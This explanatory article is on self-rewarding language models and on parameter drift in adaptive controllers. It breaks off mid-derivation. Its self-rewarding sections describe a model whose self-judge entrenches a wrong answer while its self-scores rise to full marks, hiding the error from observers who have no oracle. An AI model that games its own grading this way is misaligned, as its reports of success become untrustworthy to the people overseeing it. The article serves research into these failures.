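# Stability of language models that grade and retrain on their own outputs

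## How a language model grades and retrains on its own outputs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. After training a model on existing text, developers usually train it further on judgements of its answers. For years, most of those judgements came from people. In some newer methods, the model writes answers, scores them itself, and learns from the scores, over repeated rounds.

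One reason to have a language model grade its own outputs is the cost of human grading. Another is the concern that human graders limit how much a model can improve. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey of the field, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, that human feedback may carry little information once a model matches the people who grade it. However, a model that makes a mistake in an answer may make the same mistake when it scores the answer, and training on that score then makes the mistake more common. Engineers who build adaptive controllers, machines that adjust their own settings while they run, met a related problem decades ago, because those machines also learn from data their own behaviour has shaped.

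### The loop as a recursion

The generator is the language model when it produces answers, and the self-judge is the same model when it scores them. An oracle is an outside standard of correctness, such as an answer key, a stronger model or a human, that researchers use to measure the loop. The update is the training step that changes the weights.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, write out one round. At round $t$ the model has weights $\theta_t$. For each question $x$ the generator samples several candidate answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and the self-judge gives each a score $r_{\theta_t}(x, y_k)$. The scores sort the answers into preferred and rejected ones, and the update turns these preferences into new weights. With $U$ for the training procedure, the whole loop fits on one line:

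$$\theta_{t+1} = U\big(\theta_t,\ \{x,\ y_k,\ r_{\theta_t}(x,y_k)\}\big), \qquad y_k \sim \pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's probability distribution over answers to $x$. Training starts from the current weights, and the model with those weights also generates and grades the answers. In ordinary training on human-written text, the current weights are only the starting point. A closed loop is a process in which the updated model produces the data or the grades for its next update.

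Zhu and colleagues use the oracle, which is not part of the recursion, to define two quantities. Answer quality is the average oracle score of the current model's answers. Judge fidelity (they call it self-reward fidelity) is the agreement between the self-judge and the oracle on those same answers. Using current answers matters because a judge that was reliable on last round's answers may be poor on the ones the model writes after an update. Because the same weights produce and grade the answers, a training step that changes the answers also changes the grading.

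### Self-rewarding, self-refinement and self-distillation

Suppose the question is what an \$80 jacket costs after a shop cuts its price by 25% and later raises it by 25%. The right answer is \$75, because the cut brings the price to \$60 and the increase adds 25% of \$60, or \$15. The tempting wrong answer is \$80, reached by assuming the two changes cancel.

Suppose that in self-rewarding, the model samples four answers, three giving \$75 and one giving \$80. The self-judge scores all four, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the self-judge scores \$75 higher, the model will give the wrong answer, \$80, less often. If the scoring uses the same false idea that the changes cancel, \$80 gets the top score and becomes more common, on this question and probably on similar ones.

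Self-refinement doesn't change the model's weights, so corrections don't carry over to the next user. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its standard form, in which the model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and rewrites the answer using the feedback, repeating until a stopping rule applies. For example, a model that answered \$80 by treating two successive 25% discounts as 50% off might comment that the second discount applies to a smaller price, and correct its answer. Across seven tasks the method raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average, but on mathematical reasoning the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback step, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's comment on its mathematical work was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points.

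Self-distillation retrains the model on its own outputs, usually without grading them. In the jacket example, every answer goes into the training set, whether it is \$75 or \$80. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, did this with about 10,000 programming problems and one unchecked solution per problem. One model then solved 55.3% of test problems at the first attempt, up from 42.4%. They attribute the gain to sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens, so that training on the outputs removes stray errors at points where only one continuation makes sense. They ran a single round. Many rounds without outside data (text, labels or checks that the model did not produce) can end in model collapse, a loss of quality or variety.

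The word "self-distillation" also has a second meaning. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods in which a model learns to match a copy of itself that sees extra information, such as a worked solution or the error messages from a failed program. For the jacket, the copy would see the \$75 solution and the original would learn to imitate it token by token. A solution from an answer key is outside data, so despite the name, the model isn't learning only from itself. These methods may also be less useful than their first results implied. On coding problems held out of training, one of them lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while reinforcement learning on plain test results raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6.

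In practice, some methods combine these loops. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training a model on its raw outputs can hurt, and that it helps to have the model check them first and discard the failures. This check is a form of grading, so the method is a kind of self-rewarding. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) first trains a model to revise its answers, using an outside right-or-wrong check, and then trains it to produce the improved answer directly, so in this method refinement does change the weights.

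### How preferences change the weights

A score does nothing until a training rule turns it into new weights. Self-rewarding methods commonly use direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from an older goal, which is to find the model $\pi$ that earns a high reward $r$ without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

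$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new model's distribution over answers differs from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of difference. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward is accurate, and it preserves variety. The problem has an exact solution:

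$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one.

DPO aims at this solution without a separate reward model. It needs only pairs, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Let $h_\theta(y)$ stand for the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model:

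$$h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO then minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each step raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model in training orders the other way round from the label. With good labels this puts the effort where the model is wrong. With a false label, the hardest push falls on pairs that the model had right.

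The designer of a loop also has to choose the reference model, which can stay fixed at the original model or be updated as training proceeds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, resets it to the current model at every round. The penalty then limits how far the model can move in each round, but not how far it can move over many rounds.

### The 2024 experiment on Llama 2 70B

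Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced the term "self-rewarding" in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, on two kinds of seed data to produce model $M_1$. The first was 3,200 human-written instructions and responses from Open Assistant, a public dataset. The second was 1,630 examples of grading, written by a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 70B. The team kept only examples whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as human raters had.

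The model graded responses with a rubric of five additive points. A response earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for usefully answering its basic elements, a fourth for being clear, well organised and written in the style of an AI assistant, and a fifth for expert, closely tailored quality. No point explicitly requires the answer to be correct, so a tidy paragraph with a wrong answer could score well. The rubric's wording also had a large effect on how often the model agreed with human raters. Before any training on grading, it agreed with them on 65.1% of pairs using this rubric, but on only 26.6% using another five-point rubric that described each score as a separate category.

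A fixed outside model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts. $M_1$ sampled four responses to each prompt and scored every response three times, and the team averaged the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair unless their scores tied. DPO on 3,964 such pairs turned $M_1$ into $M_2$, and DPO on 6,942 pairs from $M_2$ produced $M_3$. Only two of the three rounds that the paper counts therefore used the model's own grades. Even in those rounds, the team used Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop each run, so the loop was not fully closed.

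With GPT-4 as the evaluator, $M_2$ beat $M_1$ on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%, and $M_3$ beat $M_2$ on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% for $M_1$ to 15.4% for $M_2$ and 20.4% for $M_3$. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favored the later models. Grading seemed to improve as well. Agreement with human raters on pairs of responses was 65.1% before training on the grading examples, 78.7% for $M_1$, 80.4% for $M_2$ and 81.7% for $M_3$.

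Most of that last gain, 13.6 of 16.6 points, came from the human-checked seed data, before the loop began. Yuan and colleagues also measured it on human responses from Open Assistant, so it is not judge fidelity in the sense above and does not show how well $M_3$ graded its own answers. The average length of the model's answers more than doubled from $M_1$ to $M_3$, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators tend to rate longer answers more highly. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, fell from 60.3% to 59.3% to 57.7%. Scores on the mathematics, coding and reasoning part of another benchmark, MT-Bench, rose slightly, from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10, but GPT-4 was again the grader. The experiment is good evidence that two rounds of self-grading can produce answers that readers prefer, but weak evidence about correctness. Yuan and colleagues expected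 the gains to level off.

Researchers have since changed the method in many ways to make the grades more reliable, and large production models now use the basic idea. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a network that acts as its own reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning trains its answering and its judging together, using written rubrics and a small set of human annotations. For tasks that are easy to verify, rules and test cases can still supply the reward. This division is sensible, but it means the model grades itself on the tasks where a reliable external check is hardest to find and errors are hardest to notice. Anthropic writes in *Claude's New Constitution* that its model Claude produces training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can help train future versions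 of Claude.

### Three meanings of "stable"

A loop can be stable in three senses. Its weights, scores and answer lengths can stay bounded. It can settle, so that each round changes the model less than the one before. Or it can settle on answers that an oracle would judge correct. A model whose accuracy swings between 60% and 80% forever is bounded but never settles. A loop can also settle on wrong answers, and this distinction matters more than the one between staying bounded and settling.

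*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this gap for models whose predictions influence the data they later learn from. For example, a bank that predicts a default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about returns the same model. In one example, a model forecasts the flip of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A parameter $\theta$ sets how far the forecast departs from even odds, and retraining follows $\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$, where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is the influence of the forecast. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2 and $\theta$ starts at zero, retraining moves $\theta$ to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and it converges to 0.25. Retraining therefore doesn't reach the value with the smallest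 prediction error once the forecast's influence is counted, which is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or about 0.33.

Suppose the model answers the jacket question with \$80 in 20% of attempts and \$75 in the rest, and the self-judge always scores one of these answers 1 and the other 0. Suppose also that each round solves the KL-penalised problem exactly, with $\beta = 1$ and the reference reset to the current model. The odds of the answer scored 1 then grow by a factor of $e \approx 2.72$ per round.

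| Round | Answers of \$80 if the self-judge favours \$80 | Average self-score | Answers of \$80 if the self-judge favours \$75 | Average self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.20 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.65 | 3% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.83 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.97 | 0.2% | 1.00 |

Both runs stay bounded and settle, one on the right answer nearly every time and the other on the wrong one. A reference fixed at the original model would stop the bad run at 40%, still twice the initial error rate. This protection depends on $\beta$. At 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used in DPO, more than 99.9% of answers are \$80 in the exact solution for the same scores. Real training stops well short of exact solutions, so these figures show the direction of change more than its speed. The average self-score climbs towards full marks in both runs, and an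 observer without an oracle cannot tell from that climb which run is the bad one.

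## Parameter drift in adaptive control and how engineers limit it

Around 1980, control engineers found a problem similar to the misleading self-score. Some self-adjusting controllers kept their measured error small, or even reduced it, while their settings moved slowly towards values that would make the machine unstable. Engineers call this parameter drift. The learned settings keep changing, and the measured error does not limit the change. Even a small disturbance can cause drift if it lasts long enough.

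### Plant, controller, reference and disturbance

Suppose a pump has to keep the water in a tank at a fixed level. Engineers call the tank and pump together the plant, meaning the system to be controlled, and they call the desired level the reference. The controller measures the actual level, compares it with the reference and sets the pump. A disturbance is an influence that the controller doesn't command, such as water from a leaky valve.

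Let $x$ be the height of the water above the desired level, $u$ the flow that the pump adds (negative when it removes water), and $v$ the trickle. The level changes at the rate

$$x' = u + v$$

where the prime means the rate of change over time. A simple controller removes water in proportion to the error, so $u = -g\,x$. The number $g$ is the gain. The level stops changing when the pump removes exactly what the valve lets in, which happens at $x = v/g$, so a higher gain leaves a smaller error.

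A high gain can make the level overshoot, because real pumps and sensors respond late. If the pump acts on the level as it was $\tau$ time units ago, a strong correction arrives after the level has already changed and pushes it too far the other way. For this plant, the swings grow over time once $g\tau$ exceeds $\pi/2$. With a delay of 0.1, the gain must stay below about 15.7 to prevent this.

An engineer who knows the plant well can choose a safe gain once and leave it alone, but aircraft made this difficult. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces much of the field to the autopilots of the 1950s, when high-performance aircraft flew in such varied conditions that no fixed set of gains could cover them all. An adaptive controller therefore has two loops. The inner loop acts on the plant, and the outer loop uses the measured error to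 adjust the inner loop's gains.

### The MIT rule

Whitaker and colleagues proposed a rule for the outer loop in 1958, which engineers later named the MIT rule. The designer first writes down a reference model, a formula for how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's commands. The error $e$ is the difference between the actual response and the model's response. With $\theta$ for the adjustable gain and $k$ for the speed of adaptation, the rule is

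$$\theta' = -k\,e\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta}$$

If the error is positive and a higher gain would increase it, the gain goes down. This is gradient descent on the squared error, the same principle used to train neural networks.

The derivative in the rule describes how the error would change if the gain moved and the plant then had time to settle. This is a fair approximation when the gain changes much more slowly than the plant responds, a condition called separation of time scales. When the two speeds are similar, the error partly reflects earlier gains. The rule therefore keeps changing the gain after it reaches the right value, overshoots, and then overshoots in the other direction. Annaswamy and Fradkov likewise say that instability is most likely when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters.

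A short calculation shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose the command passes through two lags of one second each, the only unknown is the plant's overall strength, and the pilot holds a constant command. The gain's distance from its correct value, $\varphi$, then follows

$$\varphi''' + 2\varphi'' + \varphi' + \mu\varphi = 0$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which the gain would correct itself if the plant responded instantly. The solution dies away only if $\mu$ is below 2, so adaptation must take longer than about half a second. Since $\mu$ is proportional to the square of the command, a controller that works at $\mu = 0.6$ will have $\mu = 2.4$ when the pilot doubles the command, and its oscillations will grow. Tests with small commands would not reveal this instability. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) includes the "unpredictable failure of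 the MIT rule" among the reasons practitioners were right to distrust adaptive control.

Engineers flew several adaptive schemes before anyone had analysed their stability. In his lecture *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2018) calls this period "the brave era" and lists the crash of an X-15 rocket plane on 15 November 1967 among its disasters. According to teaching slides from Lund University's engineering faculty, the X-15 carried an adaptive system from Honeywell, while MIT's was on the F-101A jet. The crash is therefore evidence about how engineers tested adaptive schemes at the time, but not about the MIT rule.

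### Laws derived from a stability proof

In the 1960s, researchers began to design the adjustment law and the proof of stability together, using a method developed by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The designer looks for an energy-like quantity that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If this quantity can never increase, the system's state stays bounded.

Take a plant whose error grows by itself at an unknown rate $a$, so that $x' = ax + u$, and again let $u = -g\,x$. Let the gain follow

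$$g' = c\,x^2$$

where $c$ sets the speed of adaptation. Now pick any constant $g^*$ larger than $a$, and define

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2c}(g - g^*)^2$$

The rate of change of $V$ is

$$V' = (a - g)\,x^2 + (g - g^*)\,x^2 = -(g^* - a)\,x^2$$

The two terms containing $g$ cancel, and the remainder is never positive. The error and the gain therefore stay bounded, and the error goes to zero. The designer doesn't need to know $a$ or $g^*$, only that a large enough gain exists. The result holds for every positive $c$, so it doesn't rely on separation of time scales.

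By 1980 several groups had extended such proofs to much broader classes of plant. However, the proofs assumed no disturbances, and that the designer knew the plant's relative degree (roughly, the number of lags between the control signal and the output).

### How a constant disturbance makes the gain drift

Setting $a$ to zero and putting the trickle back gives the water tank with an adaptive gain:

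$$x' = -g\,x + v, \qquad g' = c\,x^2$$

When the gain changes slowly, the error stays close to $v/g$. Substituting this into the second equation gives $g' \approx c\,v^2/g^2$. Multiplying both sides by $3g^2$ turns the left side into the rate of change of $g^3$, so

$$g^3 \approx g_0^3 + 3c\,v^2 t$$

where $g_0$ is the starting gain. The gain has no upper limit, although it rises more and more slowly. With $v = 0.1$, $c = 10$ and $g_0 = 1$, the formula becomes $g^3 \approx 1 + 0.3t$. These numbers are illustrative and describe no particular machine.

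| Time | Gain | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 0.015 |
| 5,000 | 11.4 | 0.009 |
| 12,900 | 15.7 | 0.006 |

If the pump has a delay of 0.1, the last row is the stability limit. The error there is about a sixteenth of its starting value, the lowest so far. Beyond the limit, the water level begins to swing, the swings make $x^2$ larger, and the gain rises faster. The law can't lower the gain, because $x^2$ is never negative. An engineer watching only the water level would have seen it improve steadily for nearly 13,000 time units before the swings began.

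The Lyapunov argument breaks down here because the disturbance adds a term $x\,v$ to $V'$. For the tank, $V'$ becomes $x\,(v - g^*x)$. The negative part, $-g^*x^2$, outweighs $x\,v$ when the error is large but not when it is small, because $x^2$ shrinks faster than $x$. With $x = v/g$, $V'$ is positive whenever $g$ exceeds $g^*$. The proof still shows that the controller will reduce a large error, but it no longer shows that the gain will stop rising once the error is small.

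Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, analyse a fuller version of this system, with an unknown growth rate and fixed feedback alongside the adaptive part. They can guarantee that the gain stays bounded if the disturbance has finite energy, meaning that the integral of its square over all time is finite. A brief disturbance meets this condition, but a small constant disturbance or a persistent oscillation does not. In their simulation with a disturbance of $2\sin(\pi t)$, the gain keeps climbing. They also point out that the adjustable quantity, which the theory treats as an estimate of the unknown growth rate, doesn't converge to the true value even without a disturbance. It acts as a gain that can only increase. A controller can therefore work well for a long time without having learned the right parameters.

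### The Rohrs experiments and the replies

In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) used such concerns to attack the whole field of adaptive control. Their test plant had a main lag of one second, which the controller's design accounted for, and a pair of lags about fifteen times faster, which it ignored. Engineers call such neglected behaviour unmodelled dynamics, and every physical machine has some. The controller adjusted two gains, $k_y$ on the measured output and $k_r$ on the command.

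One simulation used a constant command of 2.0 and added a disturbance of $0.5\sin(8t)$ to the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a steady oscillation, but a gain drifted until the loop became unstable. A command of zero with a constant disturbance of 3.0 also led to instability after a long quiet period. Rohrs and colleagues found that the drift occurred at every other frequency they tried. Reducing the disturbance only postponed the failure, because the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output. The water tank follows the same law, so halving its trickle to 0.05 delays the failure from about 12,900 time units to about 51,700.

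A disturbance that averages to zero can still push a gain steadily in one direction. The adjustment law multiplies the error by a measured signal and accumulates the product. The disturbance is present in both, so the product includes its square. For a sine wave of amplitude one, that square averages to one half, so the accumulated total keeps growing.

The experiments also revealed a faster failure. At 16.1 radians per second, the lags delay the response by half a cycle, so a correction meant to oppose the error reinforces it. A command oscillating at that frequency made the system unstable, while a slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second did not. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that designers could avoid this problem by restricting the commands, but they can't control disturbances. The paper concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs".

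Critics accepted that the simulations had found real faults, but thought the conclusion was far too broad. Anderson describes the work as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and treats the failure it reported as one of several that have an explanation and a remedy. Åström replied directly in *A Commentary on the C.E. Rohrs et al. Paper* (1985). *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984), from his department at Lund, had already shown that persistent excitation, meaning signals varied enough to determine all the parameters, plays a major role in these failures.

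In the original experiment, a constant command brings the plant to the right steady output whenever $k_r = 0.5 - k_y$. One condition can't determine two gains, so every pair on this line works equally well. The simulation started near the line, with $k_y = -0.65$ and $k_r = 1.14$, and the loop becomes unstable only when $k_y$ falls below about $-17$, much further along it. A disturbance can therefore push the gains towards instability while the command provides no information that would bring them back. A more varied command removes this freedom. Annaswamy and Fradkov report a 1986 result that, for one class of systems, all signals stay bounded if the excitation is large enough compared with the disturbance.

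Part of the dispute ended in collaboration. *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985) derives a theorem that can explain why adaptive controllers perform robustly in some practical situations and may fail in others. This position is much narrower than the one Rohrs had taken two years earlier, and better supported. Still, he and his colleagues were right about the unmodified laws. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (Karafyllis, Krstic and Aslanidis, 2024) shows a modern design in which the four adjustable parameters grow without bound under a persistent disturbance, even though the controller regulates the output very well.

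Slowing the adaptation isn't enough to prevent failure. In the tank, cutting $c$ from 10 to 1 only delays the failure from 12,900 time units to about 129,000. Small unmodelled lags can also remove a property that the stability proofs depend on, and Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) identify an instability that occurs even when adaptation is slow.

### Remedies and their costs

Engineers therefore change the adjustment law or restrict when it runs. The table shows the effect of three common changes in the tank example. The last column shows what happens if the trickle is 0.4, four times what the designer expected.

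| Change to the law | Final gain, trickle 0.1 | Final error, trickle 0.1 | Gain, trickle 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | shrinks until instability | no limit |
| Leakage of $0.001\,g$ | 4.6 | 0.022 | 11.7 |
| Dead zone of 0.02 | 5.0 | 0.020 | heads for 20, past the stability limit |
| Projection with a cap of 10 | 10.0 | 0.010 | 10.0 |

**Leakage**, also called sigma-modification, subtracts a small multiple of the gain from its own rate of change:

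$$g' = c\,x^2 - \sigma g$$

The gain stops rising when the two terms balance, at $g^3 = c\,v^2/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.001$, $g^3 = 100$, so the gain levels off near 4.6 and gets close to that value within about 1,000 time units. In machine learning, the same term appears when a training objective penalises large weights, as *Regret Analysis* (2025) notes.

Leakage also makes the controller lose useful learning. If the trickle stops, the error vanishes and the tank's gain decays towards zero. That is harmless for a tank, but a plant that is unstable by itself needs a minimum gain at all times. Karafyllis and Krstic simulate such a plant, with a growth rate of 3 and leakage of 0.5. By their formula for its resting points, the output would rest about 0.31 away from the target even with no disturbance, whereas the original law would have brought it to zero. The designer can't calculate this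 offset beforehand because it depends on the unknown growth rate. *Regret Analysis* uses a milder version, in which leakage begins only when the parameters leave a region known to contain the true values. It proves that everything then stays bounded under a bounded disturbance, but the designer has to know that region.

**A dead zone** switches the adjustment off whenever the error is smaller than a threshold, because an error this small may be entirely due to the disturbance and so carries no reliable information about the parameters. The tank's gain stops at $v$ divided by the threshold, which is 5 when the threshold is 0.02. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends the method when the designer has no model of the disturbance but can assume a hard upper bound on it. If the disturbance exceeds that bound, the method can fail. In the last column of the table, a trickle of 0.4 keeps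 the error above the threshold until the gain reaches 20, and the tank becomes unstable before then. Even when the bound is right, the controller never adapts to reduce errors below the threshold. To avoid the offset that leakage causes, Karafyllis and Krstic prefer to combine a dead zone with extra damping and an adaptation rate that falls as the gain rises.

**Projection** keeps the parameters inside a fixed region. *Robust adaptive droop control for DC microgrids* (2017), which applies the method to small electrical networks, gives a typical rule. The ordinary law runs unchanged inside the region, and at the boundary the controller removes the part of each update that points outwards. In the tank, projection permits a higher gain than the other two changes do, and so a smaller error.

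The bound is hard to choose. If the pump's delay is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the stability limit falls to about 7.9, and a cap of 10 no longer protects the tank. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection prevented drift in experiments, but that no well-defined procedure exists for setting the bound. It suggests, as one option, running several experiments without projection and watching how far the parameters move. This is reasonable on a test stand, though a run that ends before the drift becomes visible could lead engineers to set the wrong bound.

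**Stopping adaptation** means freezing the parameters once the controller performs well enough, without changing the adaptation law. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (Paredes Salazar and Goel, 2026) tested this on a half-metre aluminium beam clamped at one end. One shaker vibrated the beam at 20 cycles per second, another applied the controller's corrections, and a laser measured the movement of the free end. The controller adjusted 30 coefficients.

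A plain dead zone suits this task badly because a vibrating beam passes through its resting position 40 times a second, so the momentary error is often small even when the vibration is large. Paredes Salazar and Goel used a running average of the squared displacement $z$ instead:

$$z_{\text{rms},k}^2 = \gamma\, z_{\text{rms},k-1}^2 + (1-\gamma)\, z_{k-1}^2$$

Here $k$ counts the measurements, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how long old measurements affect the average. The coefficients freeze when the root-mean-square value $z_{\text{rms}}$ falls below 0.05 millimetres and start adapting again if it rises above that threshold. In the experiment, the average covered roughly the last ten measurements, or one cycle of the vibration.

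Without the stopping rule, the controller first suppressed the vibration and then kept adjusting until its performance deteriorated. With the rule, the coefficients stayed bounded and the vibration stayed low. The same happened in simulation, but Paredes Salazar and Goel had chosen the simulated damping and noise to encourage drift, so the physical experiment is the stronger evidence. It covers only one beam and one frequency, however, and they leave a mathematical guarantee to future work. If the threshold is lower than the controller can achieve, adaptation never stops and the drift continues, while a threshold that is too high stops adaptation before the controller has learned all it could.

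## Why an adaptive controller can fail after long good performance

The beam controller that Paredes Salazar and Goel tested got worse only after it had suppressed the beam's movement. They attribute this to a loss of information. The controller learned from the movement, so it now had little left to learn from, while the measurement noise was as strong as before. In some adaptive systems, the same loss leads to bursting, a short, violent instability after a long period of good performance. The system then often recovers by itself, stays stable for a long time, and bursts again.

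### Persistent excitation

Many adaptive controllers predict an output $y$ as $\theta^{T}\phi$. The regressor $\phi$ is a list of measured signals, and $\theta$ is the list of parameters that the controller is estimating. If the true parameters are $\theta^*$, the prediction is off by $(\theta-\theta^*)^{T}\phi$. This can be zero even when every estimate is wrong, because the mistakes can cancel for the particular signals in $\phi$. Persistent excitation excludes that possibility. Annaswamy and Fradkov define it by requiring a window length $T$ and a positive number $\alpha$ such that

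$$\int_t^{t+T} \phi(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)^{T}\,d\tau \ \ge\ \alpha I \qquad \text{for all } t \ge t_0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The condition is easier to read one direction at a time. Pick any combination of parameter errors, written as a vector $w$ of length one. Over every window of length $T$, the integral of $(w^{T}\phi)^2$ has to be at least $\alpha$. In words, the data must be varied enough that no combination of parameter errors stays hidden, and they must be so in every window. Good data at the start are not enough, because a disturbance can move the estimates later.

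A small prediction error therefore doesn't show that the parameters are right. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) illustrates this with a plant that has six unknown parameters and an input made of two sine waves. Each sine wave can determine two parameters, so this input leaves two undetermined. The parameter error never reached zero, although the theory guarantees that the prediction error does. With random noise added to the input, the estimates converged to the true values.

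Such a probing signal disturbs the plant that the controller is supposed to keep steady. Oveissi and Goel make the probing fade by tying its strength to the estimator's remaining uncertainty instead of its prediction error. They prove that the estimates can still converge as the probing vanishes, provided the probing fades more slowly than the uncertainty. The proof assumes a stable plant with fixed parameters and no disturbance. Their measure of uncertainty can never rise, so the probing would not restart if the plant changed later.

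For controllers that follow a reference model, Narendra and Annaswamy (1986), in *Robust adaptive control in the presence of bounded disturbances*, worked out how much excitation is enough for a given disturbance. Let $v_{\max}$ be the largest size of the disturbance. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the level of excitation, roughly the average signal that the reference model is sure to produce in every direction within each window. All solutions stay bounded if

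$$\varepsilon_0 > k_0\, v_{\max}$$

The constant $k_0$ comes from the reference model, which the designer chooses. If that model has a single state that returns to rest at the rate $a_m$, the formula for $k_0$ reduces to $1/a_m$. The right-hand side is then $v_{\max}/a_m$, the steady error that the disturbance alone would cause in the reference model. So the command has to produce a larger signal than the disturbance could. Narendra and Annaswamy also proved a kind of converse, that for some systems and disturbances, a parameter grows without limit under certain commands.

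These results are for continuous time and may not hold for controllers that update in discrete steps. Ma (1986) proved in *Inherent Robustness of Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Systems* that, for one class of such controllers, persistent excitation keeps the signals bounded despite any bounded noise and small unmodelled dynamics. Ma also found that very fast adaptation always reduces this protection, but that the slowest adaptation isn't necessarily the safest.

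### How a burst starts and ends

Brian Anderson linked bursting to missing excitation in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). His mechanism needs only a plant with one state and a constant target. Suppose the output grows by 20% per step if nothing controls it:

$$y(k+1) = 1.2\,y(k) + u(k)$$

The controller has to hold $y$ at 1. It has two adjustable gains, $p$ and $q$, and applies $u(k) = -p\,y(k) + q$. Together these give

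$$y(k+1) = (1.2-p)\,y(k) + q$$

The output can stay at its target of 1 whenever $1 = 1.2 - p + q$, so, as in the Rohrs experiment, there is a whole line of gains that hold it there exactly, $q = p - 0.2$. But each step multiplies a deviation from the target by $1.2-p$, so the output is stable, with deviations dying away, only if $p$ lies between 0.2 and 2.2. The table shows what happens to a deviation of 0.01 if the gains stay fixed.

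| $p$ | $q$ | Output at rest | Deviation multiplies by | Size after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | practically 0 |
| 2.1 | 1.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.00005 |
| 2.2 | 2.0 | 1 | −1.0 | 0.01 |
| 2.3 | 2.1 | 1 | −1.1 | 1.17 |

At rest, the five controllers are indistinguishable. The output is 1 in every row, and the control signal is −0.2.

Now let the controller adjust both gains by gradient descent on the squared error. Write $e(k+1) = y(k+1) - 1$ for the error and $\gamma$ for the speed of adaptation. At each step,

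$$p \ \text{changes by}\ \frac{\gamma\, y(k)\, e(k+1)}{1+y(k)^2}, \qquad q \ \text{changes by}\ \frac{-\gamma\, e(k+1)}{1+y(k)^2}$$

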